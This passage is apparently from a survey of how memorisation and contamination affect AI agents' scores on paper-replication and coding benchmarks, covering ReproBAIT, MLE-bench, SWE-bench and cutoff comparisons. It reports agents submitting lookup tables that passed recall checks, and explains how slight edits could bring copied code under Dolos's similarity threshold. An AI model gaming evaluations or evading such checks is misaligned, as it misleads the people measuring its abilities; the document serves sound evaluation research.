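The test was much more lenient than a forced guess, because its prompt told the model not to guess and to enter "unknown" for anything it didn't know. The prompt also asked for a test statistic, degrees of freedom and sample size instead of $d$ itself, so a model had to recall several numbers correctly. For example, a $t$-statistic of 3.0 with 100 degrees of freedom gives $d = 2t/\sqrt{df} = 0.60$. A model that recalled the $t$-statistic correctly but gave 120 degrees of freedom would get 0.548 and just miss the 0.05 tolerance.

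It is a little surprising that no answer came within 0.20 of the published effect, since answering 0.4 every time would be that close for any effect between 0.2 and 0.6. The model may have given very few usable numbers. Holtdirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could have learned something from a study that helps it write the analysis, even if it can't recall the effect.

The study's other main measure, whether the agent reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original paper, needs a different baseline. The agent did so in 80% of studies, but the claim it received already included the published finding, so an agent that always agreed would have matched every study without opening the data.

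### What a machine learning paper would need

A machine learning paper usually reports tables of scores and trends across settings, and repeats these results in the abstract, captions and discussion. To run a no-computation baseline, an evaluator would have to mask the results in all of these places. Reported differences can also make it possible to calculate a masked score. In the invented text classifier from the first section, an agent told that the gating layer adds 4.5 points could add this to an unmasked 79.6% to get the full model's 84.1%.

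The evaluator would then have to set a tolerance wide enough to allow for variation between training runs, but a wider tolerance makes guessing easier. If a knowledgeable reader could narrow an accuracy to an 8-point range, a random guess from that range would fall within 1 point of the true value about 25% of the time, but within 0.2 points only about 5% of the time. Salunkhe and colleagues handle part of this problem in their grading by reserving the top mark for results with a fixed seed or an average over runs.

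As with familiarity scores, comparison with a second model can help separate recall from informed guessing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example from code. The model under test completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a reference model did so for 1.2%, so most of the matches were not evidence that the tested model had memorised that set. For a paper's results, the reference could be a model from the same family with a training cutoff before the paper appeared. Its success rate on the same masked text would estimate how often guessing alone succeeds. But an older model may also be worse at guessing, so some of the difference between the two success rates might not be due to recall.

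Many of PaperBench's Result Match requirements concern the direction of an effect. Authors usually report that their own method performs best and that removing a component hurts performance, so a model would guess most directions correctly from this convention alone. When testing trends, asking for the full order of five ablations is more informative, because there are 120 possible orders.

An evaluator could adapt the effect-size probe by giving the model the paper's title and asking for a particular cell of a results table, requiring a number every time. Some questions should concern settings the authors never tested, to show how readily the model makes up a plausible score. The identification probe is less useful here, because the agent normally gets the paper as part of a replication task. Even if the evaluator removed the title and renamed the method, the agent might still recognize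 the paper from its datasets and idea.

No benchmark for replicating machine learning papers appears to have published a no-computation baseline. The closest case may be *ReplicationBench*, where 18 of the 111 tasks involve building, training or evaluating machine learning models, but it reports guess rates by model, not by type of task. PaperBench and RECLAIM would need changes before they could be used for such a baseline, because PaperBench gives the agent the paper, including its results, and RECLAIM gives the agent the target value. Muthupandiyan and colleagues, whose agents rebuild machine learning tools for biology, instead looked for memorisation in the agents' code and transcripts.

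## Looking for recalled code in the agent's files and transcripts

An agent whose model has memorised a paper's repository may write parts of it into its own submission. To detect this, an evaluator can compare the agent's code with the repository, or search the agent's transcript for details that were not in the materials it was given. Both methods can detect recalled code, which reruns and no-computation baselines miss, but neither shows how much that code contributed to the score.

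### How a plagiarism detector compares code

MLE-bench checks agents' programs with Dolos, a tool for finding plagiarism in students' programming assignments. Chan and colleagues compare each submission with the top 50 public notebooks from its Kaggle competition. They disqualify any submission that is more than 60% similar to one of those notebooks and have a person review it.

Dolos converts each program into a sequence of tokens and ignores the names the programmer chose, so `loss = score(pred, target)` and `e = f(a, b)` become the same sequence. It then fingerprints runs of 23 consecutive tokens. The similarity score is the fraction of fingerprints that the two files share.

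Changing one token breaks every 23-token run that contains it. If an agent copies a notebook but changes each token independently with probability $q$, a run stays intact with probability $(1-q)^{23}$, which is 63% at $q = 2\%$ and 50% at $q = 3\%$. Changing about one token in 40 would therefore bring a complete copy below the threshold. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more runs intact, but a model that remembers a program imperfectly could easily make that many changes.

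A reused strategy leaves even fewer traces. Suppose a winner's post recommends averaging two particular image models and training both on larger images. An agent that remembers this advice can follow it using a different library and its own functions. Its program might share almost no fingerprints with the winner's, even though the main idea came from memory. The six design choices in the AI4Code dispute are similarities of this kind.

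Chan and colleagues used Dolos to compare all medal-winning submissions with the top notebooks. No submission exceeded 60% similarity, and they found no plagiarism. This makes near-complete copies of those notebooks unlikely, but the comparison did not cover less popular notebooks or solutions posted only on GitHub.

### ReproBAIT

The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, looked for subtler signs of memory in ReproBAIT (October 2026), the test from the first section in which agents rebuild biological design tools from a paper or its abstract. It covers three tools:

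- ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes amino acid sequences for a given protein structure.
- RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures.
- A closed-source tool, which the team does not name, designs molecules.

The agents have 12 hours on one A10 GPU. They cannot browse the web but can install software packages from approved sources. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested four models three times in each condition, for a total of 72 attempts. The table shows the average score of the agents' tools as a percentage of the released tool's score on the same measure.

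| Model | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, paper | Closed tool, abstract | Closed tool, paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 101.6 | 100.7 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 100.8 | 99.5 | 101.1 (lookup) | 99.6 (lookup) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 100.7 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 100.5 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

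The abstract-only prompt for ProteinMPNN withholds the full paper but still identifies it by title, first author, journal and year. These details give a model trained on the paper a strong cue to recall it.

If a model already remembered everything useful in a paper, receiving the full text should not help. The full text of ProteinMPNN raised the average score of each of the four models, by 7.7 points overall. The gain is clear only for Claude Opus 5, at 8.5 points with a standard error of about 1.9. The other models' scores varied more between attempts. Opus therefore probably did not remember the whole paper, though it could have remembered much of it.

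#### Details missing from the materials

In the first diagnostic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a judge and reads each transcript for implementation details that the agent's materials did not supply. It labels the evidence of recall as clear, suggestive or absent. Clear evidence means the agent accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. The judge's instructions are to ignore the names of papers and models, standard programming choices, and anything in the supplied paper or data.

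Matching non-obvious details are stronger evidence of recall because they are unlikely to match by chance. Suppose an agent that recalls the code always reproduces a certain setting, and 80% of programmers who have never seen the code would choose it too. A match then favours recall by only $1/0.8 = 1.25$ to 1, and three independent matches of this kind by about 2 to 1. If only 5% of programmers would choose each setting, three independent matches favour recall by $1/0.05^3 = 8{,}000$ to 1. The evidence is weaker if the judge checked hundreds of details and reported only the matches.

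The judge found clear evidence in 7 of the 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24 flags, 17 were for ProteinMPNN, including all seven clear cases. ProteinMPNN is the oldest of the tools with public code and the most widely copied.

The seven flags for the other two tools were only suggestive, and all came from Qwen3.8-2.4T. Three were for the closed-source tool, in attempts where the agent had the full paper. These three may be mistakes because there was no public code to recall, although the model could have read discussions of the tool during training.

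Those three flags provide a rough way to estimate the judge's false positives. Suppose they are all wrong, so that the judge flags $f = 3/24 = 12.5\%$ of attempts without recall, and that it detects a share $s$ of attempts with recall. The true share with recall, $\pi$, then follows from the share it flagged for ProteinMPNN, $17/24 = 71\%$:

$$\pi = \frac{0.71 - f}{s - f}.$$

$\pi$ is 67% if the judge never misses recall and 86% if it detects 80% of cases. These estimates depend on very small counts, but false positives at this rate would not explain most of the ProteinMPNN flags.

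Nobody has measured the judge's accuracy directly. Muthupandiyan and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model is judging long transcripts from much stronger ones, and they expect errors in both directions. They argue that the agents had no reason to hide what they knew, but an agent can write remembered code without commenting on where it came from.

The judge flagged 14 of 36 attempts when agents had the full paper and 10 of 36 when they had only the abstract. Muthupandiyan and colleagues say this difference is consistent with agents using details from the paper. If so, the judge misclassified some supplied details as recalled, despite its instructions. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

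MLE-bench shows how unreliable automated screening can be. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check medal-winning runs for broken rules, and it flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview as containing predictions the agent had written by hand. Human reviewers found that every flagged case was a false positive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much newer and had a different task, so its error rate may be lower, but only a similar review would show this.

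#### Matching code

The second diagnostic is the percentage of tokens in the agent's final workspace that fall within exact matches to the original code. A match must be at least 25 consecutive tokens long, which is typically a few lines of Python. The closed-source tool has no public code to compare against. For RFdiffusion3, the overlap averaged at most 0.3% in any condition. The table gives both diagnostics for ProteinMPNN, with three attempts per row.

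| Model | Materials | Clear | Suggestive | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 2 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paper | 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Paper | 3 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 0 | 2 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Paper | 0 | 3 | 0.2% |

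Some matches have explanations other than recall. Programmers write standard training loops and import lists similarly, and an agent and the original authors may both have adapted an example from a library's documentation. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen wrote working tools for the same task with almost no overlap, so common coding patterns probably don't explain Opus's 6.3%. A direct check would measure how much of the original code appears in versions written by people who had never seen it.

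Low overlap is much weaker evidence that an agent did not use recalled code. Suppose an agent reproduces the original program but changes each token independently with probability $q$. The expected share of tokens that still lie within a match of at least 25 tokens is

$$(1-q)^{25}\,(1 + 24q).$$

This is 61% if the agent changes 5% of the tokens, 24% if it changes 10%, and 2% if it changes 20%. Unlike Dolos, an exact comparison treats a renamed variable as a change, so a model could follow the original program closely but use different names and produce almost no overlap. Extra scripts that the agent leaves in its workspace reduce the percentage further.

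For ProteinMPNN, the three conditions with the most overlap also have the three highest scores. Recalled code may have helped, or stronger models may both remember more and program better. Within a single model, more overlap did not consistently go with a higher score. Opus had more overlap when it had only the abstract but scored higher with the paper, while Kimi K3 had more overlap and a higher score with the paper.

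### Doing better than the released code

For ProteinMPNN, Muthupandiyan and colleagues also retrained the model from its released code for 12 hours on the same type of GPU. The retrained model reached 89% of the released tool's score. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101.0% working from the abstract and 109.5% working from the paper, and all six of its attempts beat the retrained model.

An agent that wrote out the original program from memory and ran it would be expected to score about 89%. Opus scored higher, so it must have done something that worked better in the available time. The same argument doesn't apply to the other models, because with the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 averaged 90.5% and 92.0%, about what a copy would achieve.

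Opus could still have started from recalled code and improved it. The team ran the released code with its original settings, which were not chosen for a 12-hour limit, so remembering the main design and adjusting the training schedule might have been enough to beat it. Opus may also have recalled improvements that other researchers published after 2022. The agents were free to use any design, and using these improvements would not increase the overlap with the original code, which contains none of them.

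The agents also had a narrower goal than the original authors, because they knew which measure the evaluators would use and could concentrate on it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute scores above 100% to this narrower goal and do not claim that the agents built better tools overall.

To find out how much recalled ideas helped, an evaluator could identify the changes that made Opus's version better than the released code and look for each one in later publications. A change nobody had published would probably have come from the agent's own reasoning or experiments, but the agent could have recalled a published one or discovered it independently.

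#### Lookup tables that passed both checks

All six of GPT-5.6 Sol's RFdiffusion3 attempts, which scored between 89.5% and 105.3%, were the lookup tables described in the first section. Yet the judge labelled all six as showing no evidence of recall, and the code overlap was 0.0%.

The diagnostics tested for the wrong thing, because an agent can build such a table from the supplied data without remembering the original tool. The team detected the problem by comparing the outputs with known structures and finding that 86% to 98% of the outputs were near-identical matches.

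GPT-5.6 Sol's low compute use also suggested a problem. At the price the team used for its cost estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts averaged about 1.4 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 12 for Opus on the same task. But the model also used much less than its allowance on the other two tools.

None of the other agents reliably reproduced RFdiffusion3. Opus's two best attempts reached 57.9% and 60.0%, but their structures varied far less in shape than natural proteins. The released code scored 0% after 12 hours of training, so the time limit may have been too short. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count no attempt at this tool as a clear success.

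### Reciting solutions to coding benchmarks

ReproBAIT measures how much original code agents used, which may be much less than they could recall. Researchers studying coding benchmarks have tested recall more directly by asking models to produce the reference solutions from memory.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task has a reference solution, which is the project developers' fix. GPT-5 received the task and its solution, then spent up to 15 turns trying to get another model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash) to reveal what it remembered. One judge rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not disclosed too much itself.

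All three models reproduced a reference solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

The GPT-5.2 example shows why the prompt matters. The prompt from GPT-5 included a hint that part of the problem was a database query that should not happen when a username is missing. A programmer could infer from this that the function should stop early if there is no username. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which is better evidence of recall because it was in the real solution and not in the hint.

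OpenAI first noticed the problem in an agent's written reasoning. The hidden tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement never mentioned. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. ReproBAIT's judge checks for this kind of evidence, which is unusually strong here because the parameter's name is arbitrary. Recall can also directly raise a score in such cases, since a correct solution with a different parameter name would have failed.

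When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its test had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and none included a complete reference solution. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs or removes 480 of the 731 tasks. It also prevents agents from retrieving solutions during the test, but says that this does not stop models from memorising solutions in training.

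#### Recalling whole repositories

The coding benchmark most similar to replication is *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which contains 186 tasks created from public GitHub projects. In each task, an agent must build a complete project from a description of the software and an empty folder, without internet access. A task counts as solved only if the finished project passes every hidden test.

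To measure recall, the team takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code and counts how many also appear in the original project. If $G_{12}$ and $R_{12}$ are the collections of runs in the generated and reference code, the measure is

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

The denominator includes only the agent's code, so an agent that wrote only a small part of the original project, word for word, would score 100%. The table shows six of the 13 models. The success rates are averages over four runs, while the containment figures come from a single run.

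| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |

Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never exceeded 50%, so common idioms and the wording of the task descriptions can't easily explain the high figures. Some current models can write out large parts of a public project from memory without anyone asking for the original code. These projects had a median of 776 stars on GitHub, so most were fairly popular but not famous. Many research repositories have fewer stars, and models may remember them less well.

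Three of the models also appear in ReproBAIT. Claude Opus 5 had the most overlap there too, though far less than its highest figures here. Since it evidently reproduces some repositories almost word for word, the lower overlap suggests that it did not write out most of ProteinMPNN's code.

Agents that wrote recalled code were not clearly more likely to pass the tests. Ding, Bi and colleagues compared success rates on tasks above and below 50% containment. The rate above 50% was 0.6 points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's high-containment group had only 25 tasks, so its difference has a standard error of about 10 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 29-point gain. The projects a model remembers may also be easier or harder than the others. The hidden tests follow a newly written description,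 so the original code may not pass them without changes.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions to refactoring tasks, which reorganise existing code, with the original developers' changes and found no sign of word-for-word recall. It concludes that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation. It also cites Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, which describe screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged problems from the headline scores.

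#### Disguising the project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether an agent's memory of a project affects its score. They first revealed SWE-bench Verified's bug descriptions piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. Human experts judged whether each reply contained information about the solution that the prompt had not supplied. They found such information in more than 65% of tasks for every model. In more than 18%, the model recalled specific changes to the code or details of the tests.

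The 65% figure is less convincing evidence of recall than the 18%, because it includes cases where a model named only the affected file or function. Someone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is without having seen the fix.

The team then disguised the projects by rewording the bug descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting the code near each bug without changing what it did. For the last two changes, they ran the projects' tests to confirm that the original bug remained and everything else still worked. The disguise lowered the agents' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

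This disguise is far more thorough than MLE-bench's rewritten descriptions, which left file and column names intact. It raises the same concern, however, that misleading names could make the code harder for anyone to understand. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the disguise to bugs that developers had reported after the models' release. Success rates on those bugs held steady, although the agents needed more steps. This makes it unlikely that the loss on the older tasks comes only from the code being harder to work with.

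The experiment does not separate memory of the solutions from familiarity with the projects. A model trained many times on Django's code and documentation can find the relevant code more easily, and renaming everything takes away that advantage even if the fix was never in the training data. Similarly, familiarity with the authors' earlier repositories could help an agent write the code for a replication even if it has no memory of the paper.

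## Comparing papers from before and after the training cutoff

If recall inflates an agent's scores, the agent should do better on papers from before its model's training cutoff than on equally hard papers from after it. An evaluator can check this with only scores and dates, without disguising the papers or reading the agent's code. But papers from different years differ in other ways besides whether the model could have read them.

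### A test on programming problems

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to problems from two websites. Codeforces hosts programming contests, and Project Euler sets mathematical puzzles that usually have a single number as the answer. Both sites rate their problems by difficulty and released many of them before and after September 2021, the training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

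The team also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how many copies a model might have seen. In simplified form, they fitted

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 G + N\,(\beta_3 + \beta_4 D + \beta_5 G),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model's answer passes a test, $D$ is the problem's difficulty, $G$ is its presence on GitHub, and $N$ is 1 for problems released after the cutoff and 0 for the others. The effect of GitHub presence is $\beta_2$ before the cutoff and $\beta_2 + \beta_5$ after it.

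Roberts and colleagues found that GitHub presence was associated with higher pass rates only for problems from before the training cutoff. This is better evidence of exposure than a drop in scores alone, because a general rise in difficulty would not explain it. Popular problems may be easier in ways the difficulty rating misses, but that should raise pass rates both before and after the cutoff, while copies in the training data can help only with the earlier problems.

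An evaluator could do the same with papers by counting copies of each paper's repository. Newer repositories have had less time to be copied, so the count should cover the same period for each, such as the first six months after release.

### What else changes with the date

If later papers need larger experiments, agents will do worse on them even if recall plays no part. Research topics also change, and a model knows less about software libraries released after its cutoff. Both differences can be mistaken for effects of recall. Evaluators can limit the first problem by comparing papers of similar difficulty, though papers have no official difficulty ratings. Wang and colleagues did this for FIRE-Bench and found that agents did not do consistently better on older tasks.

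The model may also have read some papers in the new group, which makes recall harder to detect. A stated cutoff is approximate, and companies often train a model further on newer data after the main stage. OpenAI acknowledged, for example, that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Some papers may have been available before the cutoff as preprints or early code releases.

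Suppose recall adds 10 percentage points to the success rate on papers in a model's training data, which includes 80% of the papers dated before the cutoff and 30% of those dated after it. The expected gap in success rate between the two groups is then $10 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 5$ points, half the true effect of recall. An evaluator can reduce this error by dating each paper from the first public version of its text or code and excluding papers from the months around the cutoff.

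The way researchers collect papers can distort the comparison. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests whether a language model can pick out the main results of mathematics papers. The model did better on papers posted after its release, the opposite of what recall would produce. The older papers came from a dataset that omits some of their source files, so their proofs were often incomplete. A flaw like this could hide a real benefit from recall.

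A small gap between results from before and after the cutoff is hard to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions for periods before and after its cutoff. GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on the earlier periods, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The two sets of periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty, so the paper does not conclude that its benchmark is free of contamination.

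Some gaps are much larger. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tests models on forecasting questions, accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher on questions settled before the model's cutoff than on questions settled after it. Remembering one event can be enough to answer such a question. Replicating a paper takes many steps, so having seen the paper in training would probably help less.

### Comparing two models

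A second model can correct for differences in difficulty. Suppose model A's cutoff falls between the old and new papers, while model B's falls before both. B can't have been trained on either group, so recall can't explain a gap between its two scores. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Model | Old papers | New papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff between the groups | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
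| B, cutoff before both groups | 28% | 24% | 4 points |

Subtracting B's gap from A's gives the estimated effect of exposure:

$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}}) = (40 - 30) - (28 - 24) = 6 \text{ points}.$$

This estimate assumes that A's scores would also have differed by 4 points if A had read none of the papers. The assumption can fail because A is the better model. If the old group contains more papers of moderate difficulty, which A can replicate and B can't, A will have the larger gap even without recall.

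The estimated effect also depends on whether the comparison uses differences or ratios. B's success rate is 1.17 times as high on the old papers as on the new ones. If the same ratio held for A without exposure, A would score 35% on the old papers, and the estimated effect would be 5 points instead of 6.

The estimate also includes more than memory of particular papers, because model A's training data, unlike model B's, cover the software and research topics of the period when the old papers appeared. An evaluator could narrow this difference by choosing old papers from just before A's cutoff and new ones from just after it. But a paper published just before the cutoff has had little time to spread across the web, so model A would also have less to recall.

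A reliable estimate needs many papers. Suppose every attempt either succeeds or fails, and the two models' outcomes on the same paper have a correlation of 0.5. With 50 papers in each group, the estimate's standard error is about 9 percentage points. Detecting a 6-point effect with 80% probability would take about 900 papers in each group, while PaperBench has 20 in total. Partial credit and repeated runs would reduce the number of papers needed, though probably not to 20.

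Despite these weaknesses, the second model can prevent serious mistakes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, even the models they used as clean references scored about 21 points higher on the original wording, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. If Xiao and Cheng had not subtracted this gap, they would have reported widespread contamination that wasn't there.

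### Benchmarks that models have caught up with

PaperBench no longer allows a before-and-after comparison for current models, because all 20 of its papers appeared in 2024, before those models' training cutoffs. RECLAIM uses more recent papers, from NeurIPS 2025, but the models its team tested are newer than those papers.

Finding a suitable model B is also difficult. Xiao and Cheng first used release dates to group models by whether their training data could have included a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, none was old enough to be clean, meaning unexposed, for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. In a larger set of 69, the only clean models were a few old and weak ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the sign of the estimated exposure effect depended on how they averaged over the questions. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark from the middle of the range of training cutoffs,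 where clean and exposed models had similar ability.

Some benchmarks use recent papers to try to avoid testing models on work they saw in training. ResearchCodeBench (Hua and others, 2025) has models write the lines of code that implement a paper's new contribution, and scores them against reference code. According to Ding and colleagues, it draws on papers from 2024 and 2025 and deliberately uses work from after the training cutoff. Good results on such papers are hard to attribute to recall, but measuring how much recall adds to a score requires older papers as well.

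*SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) takes a similar precaution by drawing its 100 tasks from 36 language processing papers published in 2024. In each task, the model receives the paper's description of an algorithm and the surrounding code, and writes the missing function or method. The code it writes has to pass ten test cases.

These precautions become less effective as training cutoffs move later. The papers in *SciReplicate-Bench* had public repositories from the start, and the training data of a 2026 model may include them. To keep the comparison possible, evaluators have to add new papers regularly and test current models on them. Those models can then serve as model B for comparison with newer ones. Evaluators should run these tests promptly, because companies retire old models. Updating PaperBench this way would be slow, since each new paper needs its own rubric.

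Using new papers prevents recall, but an agent can still find the results online. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical studies from after the cutoff, therefore restricts what they can retrieve. It also runs its tasks with and without the data, which helps show whether the agent needed the data to reach its answer.

Evaluators could also build private replication tasks from unpublished papers. The authors would have to agree, and few are likely to delay publication for long. Once half of the papers had been published, the evaluators could test a newer model on both halves. If it had improved more on the published half, exposure would be a likely reason, because the tasks would not have changed and the unpublished half would show how much a more capable model improves without exposure.

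### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no published answers. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked an agent to write its own paper answering it. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how controllable they are. The other was about how to detect when a tabular model's input data have shifted from what it was given before.

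The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for GPUs and full web access. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up or recall its findings. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the unclear writing. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A second run on the same question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. However, that agent found a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones.

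Agents do much better on many published papers, and one possible reason is that they can recall those papers. But the tasks Kirgis and colleagues set were also harder, because agents had to choose a method and produce something original enough for a leading conference, while a replication agent receives the method and often the result. They did not run the same test on published papers, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

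Comparing papers from before and after the training cutoff would require agents to work on equally open questions from papers that could have been in their models' training data, with those papers' authors as reviewers. Two questions in each group would still be too few, because one unusually hard question could account for the whole difference between the groups.

The agents' logs fit both explanations. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests. Unlike the agent in the first section's invented ablation study, these agents had no remembered finding to make them persist after a failed test. Poor judgement could also have made them give up, and Kirgis and colleagues list it among the main causes of failure.

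An agent can also recall related work when its question is unpublished. Nguyen saw no original positive contribution in the agent's paper and pointed to earlier publications that had already covered its ideas. The paper on personas has since become public, so later models may have been trained on it and could recall its findings. Kirgis and colleagues suggest using new unpublished papers as fresh test cases.

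### How much contamination a test can detect

If a test for contamination finds nothing, the models may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how weak a test can be. They consider a benchmark in which the model saw an unknown share $\alpha$ of the items in training. An auditor measures the model's behaviour on $m$ items, for example how well it predicts their text. If the measurements follow a distribution $P_0$ for unseen items and $P_1$ for seen ones, the benchmark as a whole gives the mixture

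$$Q_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)P_0 + \alpha P_1.$$

The quantity $\rho$ summarises the difference between the two distributions, where $\rho^2$ is the average of $(p_1/p_0 - 1)^2$ over unseen items, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two probability densities. If the model behaves the same way on seen and unseen items, $\rho$ is zero and an auditor cannot detect the exposure with any number of items. Otherwise, what an auditor can detect depends on $\alpha\rho\sqrt{m}$, so detecting a share half as large takes four times as many items.

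For a test with a false positive rate of $\tau$, the chance of detecting contamination is at most

$$\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1 + \alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 20 papers, as PaperBench does, each paper has a 25% chance of having been in the training data, and $\rho$ is 0.5. With a 5% false positive rate, no test based on this behaviour would detect the contamination more than 35% of the time.

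Real tests usually do worse than this limit. Shihab and colleagues describe a particular measurement by its efficacy $e$, the difference between its averages on seen and unseen items divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. The smallest share that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

| Efficacy | 20 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
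|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 99% | 31% |
| 0.5 | None | 50% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 56% | 25% | 8% |

"None" means the test would be too weak even if the model had seen every item. The formula assumes the auditor already knows how the measurement behaves on unseen items.

Replication scores have low efficacy. In the two-model example, a 6-point gain is only about 0.13 standard deviations of model A's pass-or-fail results on the new papers. Even with 1,000 papers, the smallest detectable share would be about 60%.

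The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes that should have given an 80% chance of detection. In all nine sets of experiments that passed their validity checks, the actual chance was lower, ranging from 1% to 74%. They got better results by simulating the test on control data before choosing the sample size.

#### Adding test items to the training data

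Shihab and colleagues tested which kinds of exposure can be detected by training a small open model, Pythia-160m, on extra text that included questions from a reading-comprehension benchmark. They measured how much better it predicted these questions than held-out ones, then subtracted the same gap in a matched model trained without the benchmark questions. The two-model comparison uses the same double subtraction. The table gives the average over five pairs of models, in standardised units.

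| What the model saw | Extra gap |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question with the answer | 0.70 |
| Text with its word order shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answer or explanation only | −0.01 |

At first, seeing only the answers appeared to leave a small trace, but the matched clean model showed the same trace, so the second subtraction removed it as a false positive. A model that had read only a summary of a paper's results might similarly pass a test based on how well it predicts the paper's text. The ranking of the other three conditions is less certain because the paraphrase condition used fewer questions. The experiment also covers only one small model and one benchmark.

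Another of their checks would be useful for comparing old and new papers. They trained a classifier to separate seen from unseen items using only the text, not the tested model's output. In six early experiments, it separated them almost perfectly because the two groups came from different sources. If a classifier can separate old papers from new ones equally well, a difference in the agent's scores may be due to topic instead of exposure.

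#### What a null result is worth

Xiao and Cheng checked what their paraphrase test could detect by applying it to models that Dekoninck and others had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The test flagged most of the models trained on the original questions but neither of the two control models. It could detect effects of roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark.

When Xiao and Cheng applied the test to 47 public models, the typical effect was zero and few models exceeded that limit. Large effects from memorised wording are therefore unlikely for most of those models, though smaller ones remain possible. The test also missed models trained on paraphrased questions. Xiao and Cheng could detect these models only by comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions.

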